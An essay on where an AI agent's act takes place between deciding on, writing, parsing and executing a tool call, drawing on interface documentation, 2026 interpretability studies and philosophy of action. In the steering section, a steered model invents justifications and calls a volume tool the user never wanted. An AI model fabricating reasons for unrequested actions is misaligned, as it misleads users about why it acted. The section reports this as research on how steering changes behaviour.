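# Where an AI agent's act occurs: deciding on, writing, parsing and executing a tool call

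## What happens between a model's output and its effect

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over several steps and uses other software. The model only produces text. To send an email, edit a file or delete a calendar entry, it writes a structured request that names an operation and supplies the details, and a separate program reads the request and runs the operation. Engineers call the operation a tool and the request a tool call, or function call.

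This division of labour makes it unclear whether the agent's act takes place in the network's computation, the writing of the request, the program's reading of it, or the running of the operation. Usually these events follow one another so closely that nobody needs to tell them apart. But when the sequence stops partway, someone reading the log has to judge whether the assistant cancelled a meeting, tried to, or only decided to.

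Philosophers who ask what an action is often begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what remains of my raising my arm once I subtract the arm's going up. The causal theory, possibly the most widely accepted answer according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, holds that an intentional action is an event, such as a bodily movement, caused by the agent's mental states. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, and it can exist before the agent takes any step towards doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have intentions, but anyone willing to say that an AI agent cancelled a meeting still faces the question of where that act occurs.

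### Tokens, prompts, schemas and the harness

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a fixed dictionary maps to integers. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) describes one round of the process, in which software turns the input text into tokens, samples new tokens from the model, and turns those back into text. The model generates tool calls the same way as any other text, one token at a time. Given an input c and the output so far, x₁ to xₜ, the network computes a probability p(xₜ₊₁ | c, x₁, …, xₜ) for every entry in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one entry, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

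The input c is the prompt. In Codex, besides the user's message, it contains general instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on the working directory, and the whole conversation so far. Tools enter the prompt as text. For each one, the developer writes a schema, a formal description of the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. OpenAI's guide to function calling explains that the company's servers insert these descriptions into the system message, in a syntax it trained the model on. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar step for the Claude models.

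The code behind a tool runs outside the model. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning how tools behave by using them, defines a tool as four parts: a name, documentation, a list of parameters, and an executable function e. The model receives only the first three and uses them to generate a call consisting of a name and arguments. "The system" then computes the result r = e(arguments) and adds it to the context.

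The harness is ordinary software that builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs tools and returns results. Bolin calls the harness the agent, so the model requests a tool call and "the agent executes the tool call". More commonly, "agent" means the model and harness together, which leaves open which of the two acts.

### One cancelled meeting, stage by stage

Suppose an assistant has a tool called cancel_event(event_id), and a user tells it to cancel the 3 pm meeting. The day's calendar already stands in the prompt and lists that meeting as evt_1500. The developer's schema might look like this:

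```json
{
  "name": "cancel_event",
  "description": "Cancel one event in the user's calendar",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "event_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  }
}
```

If all goes well, the developer's application receives a response containing this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "cancel_event",
  "input": { "event_id": "evt_1500" }
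}
```

The layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. OpenAI's layout differs in small ways. For example, the arguments arrive as a string that the application has to decode.

The network processes the entire prompt before it produces the first token of a call, and at some point it settles whether to call a tool or answer in prose. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces this choice to a compact direction in the network's internal activations that carries over between tools and phrasings of the request. A developer can make this choice instead, using OpenAI's tool_choice setting to require some call or force a particular tool. Open Responses' *Specification*, an open standard for model interfaces, recommends forcing a tool when the application has already picked it and needs the model only for the arguments. Forcing cancel_event means the developer has already decided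 that the model will request a cancellation, but the network still has to find evt_1500.

In the next stage, emission, the model produces the text of the call, up to the token that ends it. An application can monitor this text as the model produces it. When OpenAI streams a call, it first sends an event with the tool's name, then fragments of the arguments, then a final event with the complete call. A program monitoring the stream would therefore receive the name of the cancellation tool before the arguments that identify the meeting.

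The model then stops generating. Anthropic's interface reports why each response stopped, and the reason is "tool_use" when the developer must run a call. A response also stops when it reaches its token limit, sometimes in the middle of a call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to send such a request again with a higher limit. Once generation stops, the harness has control. The network does no further work on this conversation until the harness sends its next request, so any change to the calendar occurs while the model is idle.

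Next, software parses the output by recognising a stretch of it as a call and extracting the tool name and arguments. With commercial models, the provider's servers do at least part of this work, which is why the developer receives a structured object instead of raw tokens. A schema check then tests whether the required arguments are present and of the right type. A call without an event_id would fail this check as malformed. The application may also show the model a tool but forbid its use. Under the Open Responses standard, the server must reject or suppress any call to a visible tool that is not on the allowed list. Some harnesses pause at this point so that a person can approve the call, and OpenAI offers a setting for this on tools that run on remote servers.

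In the execution step, the harness runs the named operation. It passes "evt_1500" to the cancel_event function, which would typically send its own request to a calendar service. Execution can fail for reasons unrelated to the model; Anthropic's example is a weather service that returns a server error. If the calendar service accepts the request, the meeting disappears from the calendar.

Finally, the harness turns the function's return value into text and adds it to the conversation, labelled with the identifier of the call it answers. Anthropic's format puts this result in a message whose role is "user", although no user wrote it. The network then runs again on the whole conversation, including its own call and the result. It may emit another call or finish with a message telling the user that the meeting is cancelled. Such messages tend to be in the first person. In Bolin's example, Codex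 reports "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the file reached the disk only because the harness carried out the model's calls.

### Parse, run, convert

Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, wanted a way to compare agent designs without getting lost in their code. They compress the later part of the chain into one line:

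F_action(α) = R⁻¹( A_action( R(α) ) )

Here α is a piece of the context, in this case the text of the call. R parses it into program variables. A_action is an ordinary program function that takes those variables and returns a value, and R⁻¹ converts that value back into text.

In the meeting example, R turns the emitted call into event_id = "evt_1500". A_action is cancel_event, which runs on that value and returns, say, status = "cancelled". R⁻¹ converts this to the text {"status": "cancelled"}. A companion formula appends the text to the context, where the model reads it in the next round.

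Jia and colleagues call this whole expression an "agent action". It doesn't include writing the call, because the formula takes α as given; a separate "session function" covers the step from the prompt to the model's response. The expression also leaves out the cancelled meeting. cancel_event appears only as a function from an identifier to a return value, and the only side effect in the notation is the growth of the context.

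A different formalism puts the word "action" on the other side of the line. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025), the model reads the conversation history hₜ and outputs an action aₜ, which is the tool call itself:

aₜ = LLM(hₜ), and then (eₜ₊₁, oₜ) = aₜ(eₜ)

The second equation applies the action to the state of the environment, eₜ, and returns a changed environment and an observation, oₜ. The calendar is now included, as part of e. But aₜ stands for both the text the model wrote and the operation that changes the environment, so the notation leaves out the parsing step. Both notations are meant for people who build agents, and neither comes with an argument about agency. The difference between them is a reason not to infer where an act occurs from how engineers use the word "action".

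### Whose computer runs the tool

The formula doesn't specify who runs A_action, and in practice this varies. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sorts tools by where their code runs. Most calls go to tools for which the developer writes the schema and the developer's application runs the code. For a few common operations, such as shell commands and file editing, Anthropic publishes the schema and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with that exact schema, but the developer's application still runs the code. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also runs the loop for these tools, and the developer usually sees a call only after it has run, next to its result. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, these calls have their own block type, server_tool_use, so that an application can tell them from calls it has to run itself.

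Third parties can run tools too. OpenAI supports built-in tools, developers' own functions, and remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Open Responses explains that with MCP, the code belongs to an external server, but control does not return to the developer before the tool runs. The request to cancel evt_1500 might therefore run on the developer's machine or on a calendar company's server, and the model's text could be nearly the same in both cases.

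A call to a provider-run tool can also be written some time before it is executed, even when nothing has gone wrong. Claude sometimes calls a server tool and a developer's tool in the same batch. Anthropic's servers then wait to run the server tool until the developer has returned the other tool's result. Until then, the response contains the complete server call, and the only sign that it has not run is that it has no result block.

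Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a process in which the model requests an operation and other code runs it. Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own". The same page says of actions with side effects, such as sending an email, that "only a tool can perform them". OpenAI instructs developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result".

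The wording is less consistent elsewhere. *Handle tool calls* says of server tools that "Claude runs the tool internally", which contradicts the other page if "Claude" means the model in both places. Here it more likely means the hosted service, including the harness. Open Responses marks a piece of output as "completed" when the model has finished emitting its tokens "and / or" a tool call has completed successfully, so the same status covers both finished writing and finished execution. Because these pages are meant to tell programmers what code they have to write, they are good evidence about which machine does what but much weaker evidence about who acts.

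### The candidate answers

Little published work directly addresses where in this chain the agent acts. The five answers below are inferred from the chain's stages, and no source cited here defends them as rival theories of tool calls.

One view is that the agent acts when the network settles on the call, and that the later steps only transmit that decision. A second is that the agent acts by writing the call. "Cancelling the meeting" then describes that same act by its consequence, much as Donald Davidson held that flipping a switch and alerting a burglar can be one action under two descriptions. A third view places the act at parsing, because the text is only a string until some software treats it as a call. A fourth places it at execution, because nothing happens in the calendar until cancel_event runs. A fifth treats the act as the whole process from decision to effect, just as walking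 home is one act with many steps.

When everything works, all five agree that the assistant cancelled the meeting. They part ways over the failures:

| Where the chain breaks | Decision | Emission | Parsing | Execution | Whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token limit cuts the call off before the identifier | acted | not yet | not yet | not yet | begun |
| The call is complete but lacks event_id, and the schema check rejects it | acted | acted | not yet | not yet | begun |
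| The call is valid, and a person refuses approval | acted | acted | acted | not yet | begun |
| The function runs, but the calendar service is down | acted | acted | acted | unclear | begun |
| The meeting is cancelled, but the result never reaches the model | acted | acted | acted | acted | finished, if the stretch ends at the effect |

When a person refuses to approve the call, the assistant has still acted if the act is the emission, and the person has blocked the consequences. If the act is the execution, the assistant only asked and did nothing to the meeting. The choice also changes the number of acts. According to Anthropic, Claude will usually correct and resend an invalid call two or three times before it gives up and apologises to the user. If the schema check rejects two attempts to cancel the 3 pm meeting and the third is executed, the agent acted three times counting by emission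 but once counting by execution.

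## The decision inside the network, before any call is written

If an assistant acts when its network settles on a call, researchers should be able to find a trace of that moment before the first token of the call appears. Several groups looked for such a trace in 2026 and found internal states that predict whether a model will call a tool. They could often reverse the outcome by altering those states, but it is less clear that any of the states is a decision.

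### Reading and altering a network's state

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation or hidden state. Let h be the activation at one layer and one position. Each position can draw on all the positions before it, so h at the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole request. The network predicts the first token of its response from that position.

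A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from h. To build one, researchers run the model on many prompts, record h each time, and note whether the model went on to call a tool. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

comes out near 1 when a call follows and near 0 when it doesn't. The usual score on fresh prompts is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a randomly chosen call than to a randomly chosen non-call. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

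A good score means that the information is present in h, but the network may make no use of it. To find out, researchers interfere with the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy h from one run into the same place in the other, and let the second run continue. If the second run now ends as the first did, the copied state carried whatever made the difference. In steering, they add a vector to h. A common recipe takes the average activation before calls, μ₊, and subtracts the average before non-calls, μ₋:

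v = μ₊ − μ₋, and then h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away from one.

### Predicting a call before the reasoning starts

Many models write reasoning before they answer or call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether models choose between these before or after reasoning. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a request for missing information, or an admission that the available tools can't help. The second benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tasks that a tool can solve with requests that no available tool fits.

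Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Predictability dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The probes' early prediction agreed with their prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late prediction matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

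The team then computed a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning and tried to reverse the model's choice, using 100 held-out examples for each direction. The strongest setting gave these results:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

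Steering with a control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, reversed 0% of choices for every model and benchmark, so a general disturbance of the network doesn't explain the effect.

In one example, a user types "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe estimates the probability of a call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play audio and tells the user so. With steering, it mentions the same mismatch in its reasoning, but then treats setting the volume as the correct response and calls set_volume with a value of 100.

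The team used two other language models as judges to compare the steered and unsteered reasoning. The judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered model mainly invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish that the user never expressed. In other examples, steering did not change the call. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model wrote far more reasoning about how to fill in the location and then made the same call as before.

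### One verb and one layer

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* studies Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so the first token of output shows the model's choice by being either a marker that opens a call or ordinary text. The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. For example, the model calls the file-writing tool when told to "save" a function body in a file, but answers in prose when told to "explore" the same function body. They kept only the 500 pairs that showed this contrast and set 200 aside for testing.

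Patching showed that the verb's effect is at the verb's own position in the earlier layers and moves to the last position of the prompt in later layers. When the researchers copied the activation at that last position in layer 24 from a "save" run into the matching "explore" run, the model opened a call on every test prompt. They then averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 training pairs. Adding this average produced a call on every "explore" prompt in the test set, and subtracting it removed the call on every "save" prompt.

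These pairs are an easy test, because the researchers had selected them for a clean contrast. They also tried the same vector in multi-turn telecom conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, with thousands of tokens of history and between 16 and 43 tools. There, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0%, respectively. Results varied widely across other models, each tested with its own vector. Qwen3-14B lost 97.0% of its calls, while Qwen3.5-4B gained calls on only 7.5% of its text turns. So the vector does influence calls in long conversations, but other things in the network can outweigh it.

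The study also traced where the tendency to call comes from. The prompts contained role instructions, a tool schema and a format template, which is the text that shows the model how to write a call. With all three, the average probability of opening a call was 0.85 for a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 for an analysis verb such as "discuss". Without the format template, both probabilities fell below one in a million.

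That drop is not very surprising, since a prompt without the template doesn't show the model what a call looks like. The reverse test, with the format template but no tool schema, is more informative. The probability was above 0.99 even when the user only asked for discussion. Adding the schema made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request.

Analysis verbs seem to suppress this tendency. When the researchers switched off the five internal features that suppressed calls most, the model opened a call on 25.5% of the analysis prompts, with the wording unchanged. Verbs like "save" mostly leave the tendency unchanged. In this setting, then, the apparent decision to call is largely a default that nothing has stopped, and that default comes from text the harness puts in the prompt.

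The state at layer 24 forms during the same pass through the network that produces the first token of the call, and the next eleven layers turn that state into the token. When a model writes no reasoning first, the supposed decision therefore precedes the first token by only a fraction of the computation for that token, which matters for the view that the agent acts when the network decides.

Opening a call settles little about which tool it will use or with what arguments. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering from one tool towards another switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs across eight models. In the example of the 3 pm meeting, the network's state could determine that it will make some call before anything in it favours cancel_event, or determine that it will call cancel_event before it has picked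 out evt_1500. It would have decided to cancel that particular meeting only once it had picked out evt_1500 as well.

### Needing a tool without calling it

Two more studies test whether a network represents its need for a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of 18 environments, ranging from arithmetic to finding free slots in a schedule. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models.

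The models' behaviour matched their need for a tool much less closely. Without special instructions, the smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models wrote that they were going to call a tool but then produced almost no valid calls, and Llama-3.1-8B went from about 3,700 calls to two.

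The probe still scored above 0.9 on both models, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. However, the probe reads the network's state before the model generates any reasoning, so bad reasoning could not have lowered its score. The result shows only that useful information was available at the start and had little effect on the output.

Software outside the network can use that information. Sun and colleagues had a program read the probe and write the opening sentence of the model's response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Here the harness does much of the deciding, although it relies on a signal from inside the model.

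Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They counted a model as needing a tool if it got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. By that standard, four models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and on 30.8–41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Llama-3.2-3B answered without a needed calculator on 39.0% of the arithmetic problems, while Qwen3-8B called an unneeded one on 38.2%.

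In the two models whose errors the team traced case by case, the need probe was usually right when the model's choice was wrong. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at the point where the network picks its next token. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Moving the activation along the need direction would therefore hardly change the call probe's reading. Steering along the call direction did change behaviour, correcting 66.2% to 100% of the wrong choices in the two models the team steered.

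The "doing" half of this gap has better support than the "knowing" half. Cheng and colleagues point out that their evidence about need is only correlational, because no output directly shows what a network encodes about its own limits. The need probe may be detecting how hard a question looks. A network could encode that the numbers in a sum are long without encoding that it will get the answer wrong. The probe does better on arithmetic, where long sums look hard, than on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives few clues. Sun and colleagues likewise say they have not shown that their probe is independent of surface cues.

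Only the call direction could be the decision. Even on the generous reading, needing a tool just gives the model a reason to call one, and people often see a good reason to do something without deciding to do it.

### Does early predictability mean an early decision?

A probe may correctly predict whether a model will call a tool before the model has decided, because the prompt largely determines what the model will do. Some benchmark prompts make the outcome fairly obvious. When2Call, for example, includes requests with no tools attached, so a probe could predict the absence of a call from any activation that encodes the request and the list of tools. A useful check would be to train a classifier on the words of the prompt alone and see how much the activations add. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include that comparison in their main results.

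Their steering results are stronger evidence, because they show that the direction affects the choice. But the team computed the vector from the state before the reasoning, then applied it both while the network processed the prompt and while it generated its output. A reversal under those conditions shows that the direction matters at some point, but not that the early state had already fixed the result.

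The reasoning also seems to contribute to the decision. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest push induced calls in 62% of the When2Call examples with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning only justified a choice the network had already made, switching it off should make little difference. Some of the gap could be due to longer output, which gives the vector more tokens to act on.

The dip in predictability suggests that the choice becomes unsettled again once the model starts to reason, but there is another possible explanation. Early in the reasoning, an activation may mostly serve to predict the next few words, such as "I need to figure out". The tendency towards a call could remain at earlier positions, where the network can still access it but a probe at the current position would miss it. Disagreements between early and late readings, which occur in up to a fifth of cases, are better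 evidence that the choice becomes unsettled. Some will be errors of the early probe, but in others the model probably tended towards one choice at first and then made the other. "Tendency", a word that Esakkiraja and colleagues also use, describes the early state better than "decision".

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about the same inference since 1983, when Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain initiates the act before the person is aware of wanting to act, though he thought the person could still veto it.

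The philosopher Alfred Mele replied that the early activity might be an urge or a preparation that precedes the decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that much of the build-up is random drift that reaches the threshold for movement. Averaging backwards from completed movements would then show a steady rise even if nothing was decided until near the end.

Mele's objection applies directly to tool calls, since a probe that predicts the outcome well may be detecting a leaning rather than a decision. Schurger's applies less well, because researchers train these probes on runs both with and without a call. Early predictability is also less surprising in a model than in Libet's participants, because a prompt contains many reasons for or against a call, while the participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

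Much of the dispute over Libet's experiments concerned when people become aware of their decisions. The tool-call studies have no counterpart to that, and a model's written reasoning is not a report of when it became aware of anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes notice concepts that researchers inject into their activations and can recall some earlier internal states, but only in certain scenarios. Researchers don't need a report of awareness to test whether the choice was already settled.

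Later experiments found that people could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by steering only the last token of the prompt and leaving the reasoning alone, or by keeping the early state and substituting reasoning that argues for the opposite choice. If the early state determined the choice whatever reasoning came in between, it would be fair to say that the network had decided early.

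### Is the state an intention?

Even if a later experiment found a state that reliably settles the choice, that state might not be an intention. On Michael Bratman's influential account, as *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) summarises it, intentions store the results of deliberation for later use and commit the agent to them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment". It says that intentions require the agent to find a means of achieving them, rule out incompatible intentions, and lead the agent to track whether its attempts succeed.

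The tool-call findings only partly match this list. In the "baby Shark" example, the steered model looks for a way to make a call, much as someone with an intention looks for a means. But the filter is missing, because the model goes ahead after noting that the tool can't play music. The experiments also end once the model has made its choice, so they provide no evidence about whether it keeps track of success.

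Some philosophers and computer scientists think the search for a decision inside the network is misguided. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model's outputs only seem to be about things, that this apparent meaning derives from people, and that the model neither owns its outputs as commitments nor produces them for reasons. On this view, a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully describes how the model operates, and random sampling adds variety without adding choice. Steering results don't answer this argument, because a vector can control an output without making it a commitment. A critic could reply that a complete description of a brain's neurons would not mention reasons either. Keshet's standard is also demanding. It is meant for moral responsibility, which acting doesn't require, since a dog that opens a door has done something even if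 nobody would hold it responsible.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency people attribute to them. It discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words have real meaning because the network produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, the paper argues, this leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. The same question arises for tool calls, because an internal state could be about cancelling a meeting, as a sentence can be, without being an intention to cancel it.

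Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal directions to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. Results for the tool-call vector lend this some support. In Qwen3-8B, the vector removes every call in the selected coding prompts but only about a third of the calls in telecom conversations, so the label "decision to call" fits the coding prompts much better.

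In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions in the main philosophical theories of representation. That would remove one obstacle to crediting models with beliefs and intentions. But an intention requires both representations and dispositions to act, and they mostly discuss representations.

Ward (2026) offers a test that fits the tool-call case more closely. For Ward, a directive state, meaning one that shapes what a system does, counts as a representation when it helps explain how the system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. The tool-call vector partly meets this test, since it works for web searches, database queries and emails as well as for code, but the outcome that stays constant across these cases is the token that opens a call. A state that represented the cancelled meeting as a goal should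 also lead the model to try another route when cancel_event fails, and opening a call doesn't show that the vector does this.

Whether a model's states before a tool call count as intentions may not have a yes-or-no answer. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams suggests that intentions have a cluster of features, and that a model's states might have some of them and lack others. The tool-call states clearly direct behaviour. The evidence that they involve commitment is mixed, and evidence of planning would have to come from tasks longer than a single choice about whether to call a tool.

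Even a genuine intention inside the network would not be enough to establish the decision view, because someone who intends to cancel a meeting hasn't yet cancelled it and may not have started. Many philosophers accept that deciding is itself a mental act, so a defender could say that an act does occur inside the network. But that act would be deciding to cancel the meeting, and the user asked the assistant to cancel it.

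## Writing the call as the agent's basic action

Writing the call is the last thing the model does before the harness takes over. Philosophical work on basic actions, which an agent performs directly rather than by doing something else, offers a reason to treat writing the call as the act and everything later as its consequence. The philosophers discussed below were writing about people, so applying their arguments to tool calls is an extrapolation.

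### Danto's regress and Davidson's answer

People do many things by doing other things. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man poisons the inhabitants of a house by pumping contaminated water, and he pumps by moving his arms. Arthur Danto argued that such a series must end somewhere. If an agent could do A only by doing B, B only by doing C, and so on without limit, the agent could never begin, because there would always be something else to do first. So anyone who does anything must do some things directly.

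Small's *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* (2018) restates the regress in terms of know-how. Someone might know that they can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion, but they can use this knowledge only if they know how to mix a Martini. If all they have for that is another recipe, they must also know how to carry out its steps. Even infinitely many recipes wouldn't help, because each would still depend on another. The agent needs some know-how that they can put into practice without a recipe.

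The regress leaves open which actions are basic. Davidson answered that bodily movements are, and that there are no other actions. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, sets out the reasoning. Danto and Joel Feinberg held that someone who opens a door by moving their arm performs two actions, and that moving the arm causes the opening. Davidson objected that moving the arm already causes the door to open, so no separate action is needed in between. "Opening the door" must therefore describe the arm movement by its result. Similarly, if a queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison runs into his ear, she has nothing left to do once her hand has moved. Davidson concluded that people only ever move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature".

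The parallel claim about tool calls is that a model only ever emits tokens, and the harness does the rest. If the model writes a call to cancel_event and the calendar service then deletes the 3 pm meeting, "cancelling the meeting" describes the model's act of writing the call in terms of its result. On this view, the model does the same thing whether the tool runs on the developer's machine or on a calendar company's server.

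The parallel is imperfect because a harness may check the call against a schema or ask a person to approve it, and nothing similar happens between the queen's movement and the poison's effect. Davidson also counted a movement as an action only if it was intentional under some description, and the evidence that models have intentions is mixed. The parallel therefore suggests where the model's act would occur if it performs one, but doesn't establish that it does.

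### Three senses of "basic"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things that philosophers have meant by "basic":

- An action is know-how basic if the agent knows how to do it directly, and not by way of some other type of action.
- It is causally basic if no other action causes it.
- It is teleologically basic if the agent does not do it by means of another action.

An action can be basic in one of these senses but not in another. A baseball pitcher may be able to move her hands in exactly the right way only by pitching, which makes the pitch know-how basic. But she pitches by means of moving her hands, so the pitch isn't teleologically basic. Whether it is causally basic depends on whether moving her hands is a separate action that causes the pitch.

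They come apart for tool calls too:

| Candidate | Know-how basic? | Causally basic? | Teleologically basic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Yes, as a bare ability | Only if no earlier emission led to it | Yes, if emitting it is an action at all |
| The whole cancel_event call | Plausible for a practised schema, doubtful for a new one | Yes, unless earlier text counts as an action | Yes, unless the tokens are means to it |
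| Cancelling the meeting | No | Only if it is the same act as writing the call | No |

The best evidence of know-how comes from tools that a model practised using in training. Anthropic reports that Claude calls tools with trained-in schemas more reliably than equivalent custom tools, and recovers better from errors. This suggests that writing such a call has become a routine of its own. Small notes that what an agent can do directly varies between agents and changes over time, and quotes Kieran Setiya's example of a pianist who at first plays C sharp by moving her fingers in a certain way and later simply plays it.

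But the developer invented cancel_event, so the model has to work out the call from the schema in the prompt. It may do this by combining things it has practised, such as laying out a call and copying an identifier. In that case, the know-how basic actions are smaller than the call. Anthropic gives no figures, though, and practice can make people more reliable even when they are still following a recipe, so the difference in reliability is only weak evidence about how the model's know-how is organised.

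Causal basicness favours a unit smaller than the call. Every token after the first is partly an effect of the tokens before it, so if emitting each token is an action, only the first emission is causally basic. When the model writes out its reasoning before the call, even emitting the token that opens the call isn't causally basic. The call's own tokens are parts of it rather than causes of it, so they don't prevent the call from being causally basic.

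Writing the call is a strong candidate for the agent's basic action in the teleological sense. Small quotes Helen Steward's observation that when she types, she may consciously decide on the words but doesn't need to supervise her fingers. Many philosophers think basic actions generally work like this: the agent intends the action down to a certain level of detail, and automatic processes handle the rest. On this view, a model writes a call as a typist writes a word, and the tokens correspond to finger movements. Cancelling the meeting is not teleologically basic, because the model does it by writing the call.

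### Why stop at the call?

If each token is an action, the agent acts dozens of times while writing a single call. Researchers who use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, have to define what counts as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes two common definitions. When a model answers a single problem, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. For a model that works with tools over many turns, the action is each turn's complete response.

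*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of a model called ROME, uses a unit that runs from one interaction with the environment to the next and typically ends in a tool call. It justifies this choice by saying that "the vast majority of tokens have no external effect". *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) allows an action to be a sequence of more primitive actions, so both a call and its parts can count as actions.

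Writing the opening marker, the token that *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* used to tell calls from prose answers, is also a candidate for the basic action, but the marker names neither the tool nor the meeting. If the model stopped there, nobody could tell from the output what it had been about to do.

Researchers choose these units to make training work, so the units need not be units of agency. Zhang explains that a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps led to it. If every step gets the same credit, one wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

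The reason given in *Let It Flow* is still relevant, because a complete call can change something outside the model and a fragment usually can't. But this depends partly on the harness. If a harness started looking up the user's calendar as soon as the name cancel_event appeared in the stream, a fragment would have an effect too. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) goes further and holds that the generated sequence "is not the environment action itself", because a parser still has to extract the action from it.

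### Thompson's stone

Michael Thompson questions whether there are any basic actions in the teleological sense. Suppose someone intentionally pushed a stone from α to ω, passing β about halfway. If asked why they were pushing it to β, they could have answered, "Because I'm pushing it to ω." So pushing it to β seems to be an intentional action that serves the longer one. The same reasoning applies to a point halfway to β, and so on without end. Small notes that the argument doesn't depend on movement. Someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited until 12:02, because they were waiting for the bus.

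Applied to a tool call, the argument begins in the same way. The model wrote the first half of the call because it was writing the call, and the first quarter because it was writing the first half. The division stops at a single token, though, because a model cannot emit half of one. This favors the token over the call as the basic action. The version of the argument about time can divide further, because the network takes time to compute each token, layer by layer. But those smaller parts are not pieces of writing, and it is hard to see why anyone would call them intentional actions of the model.

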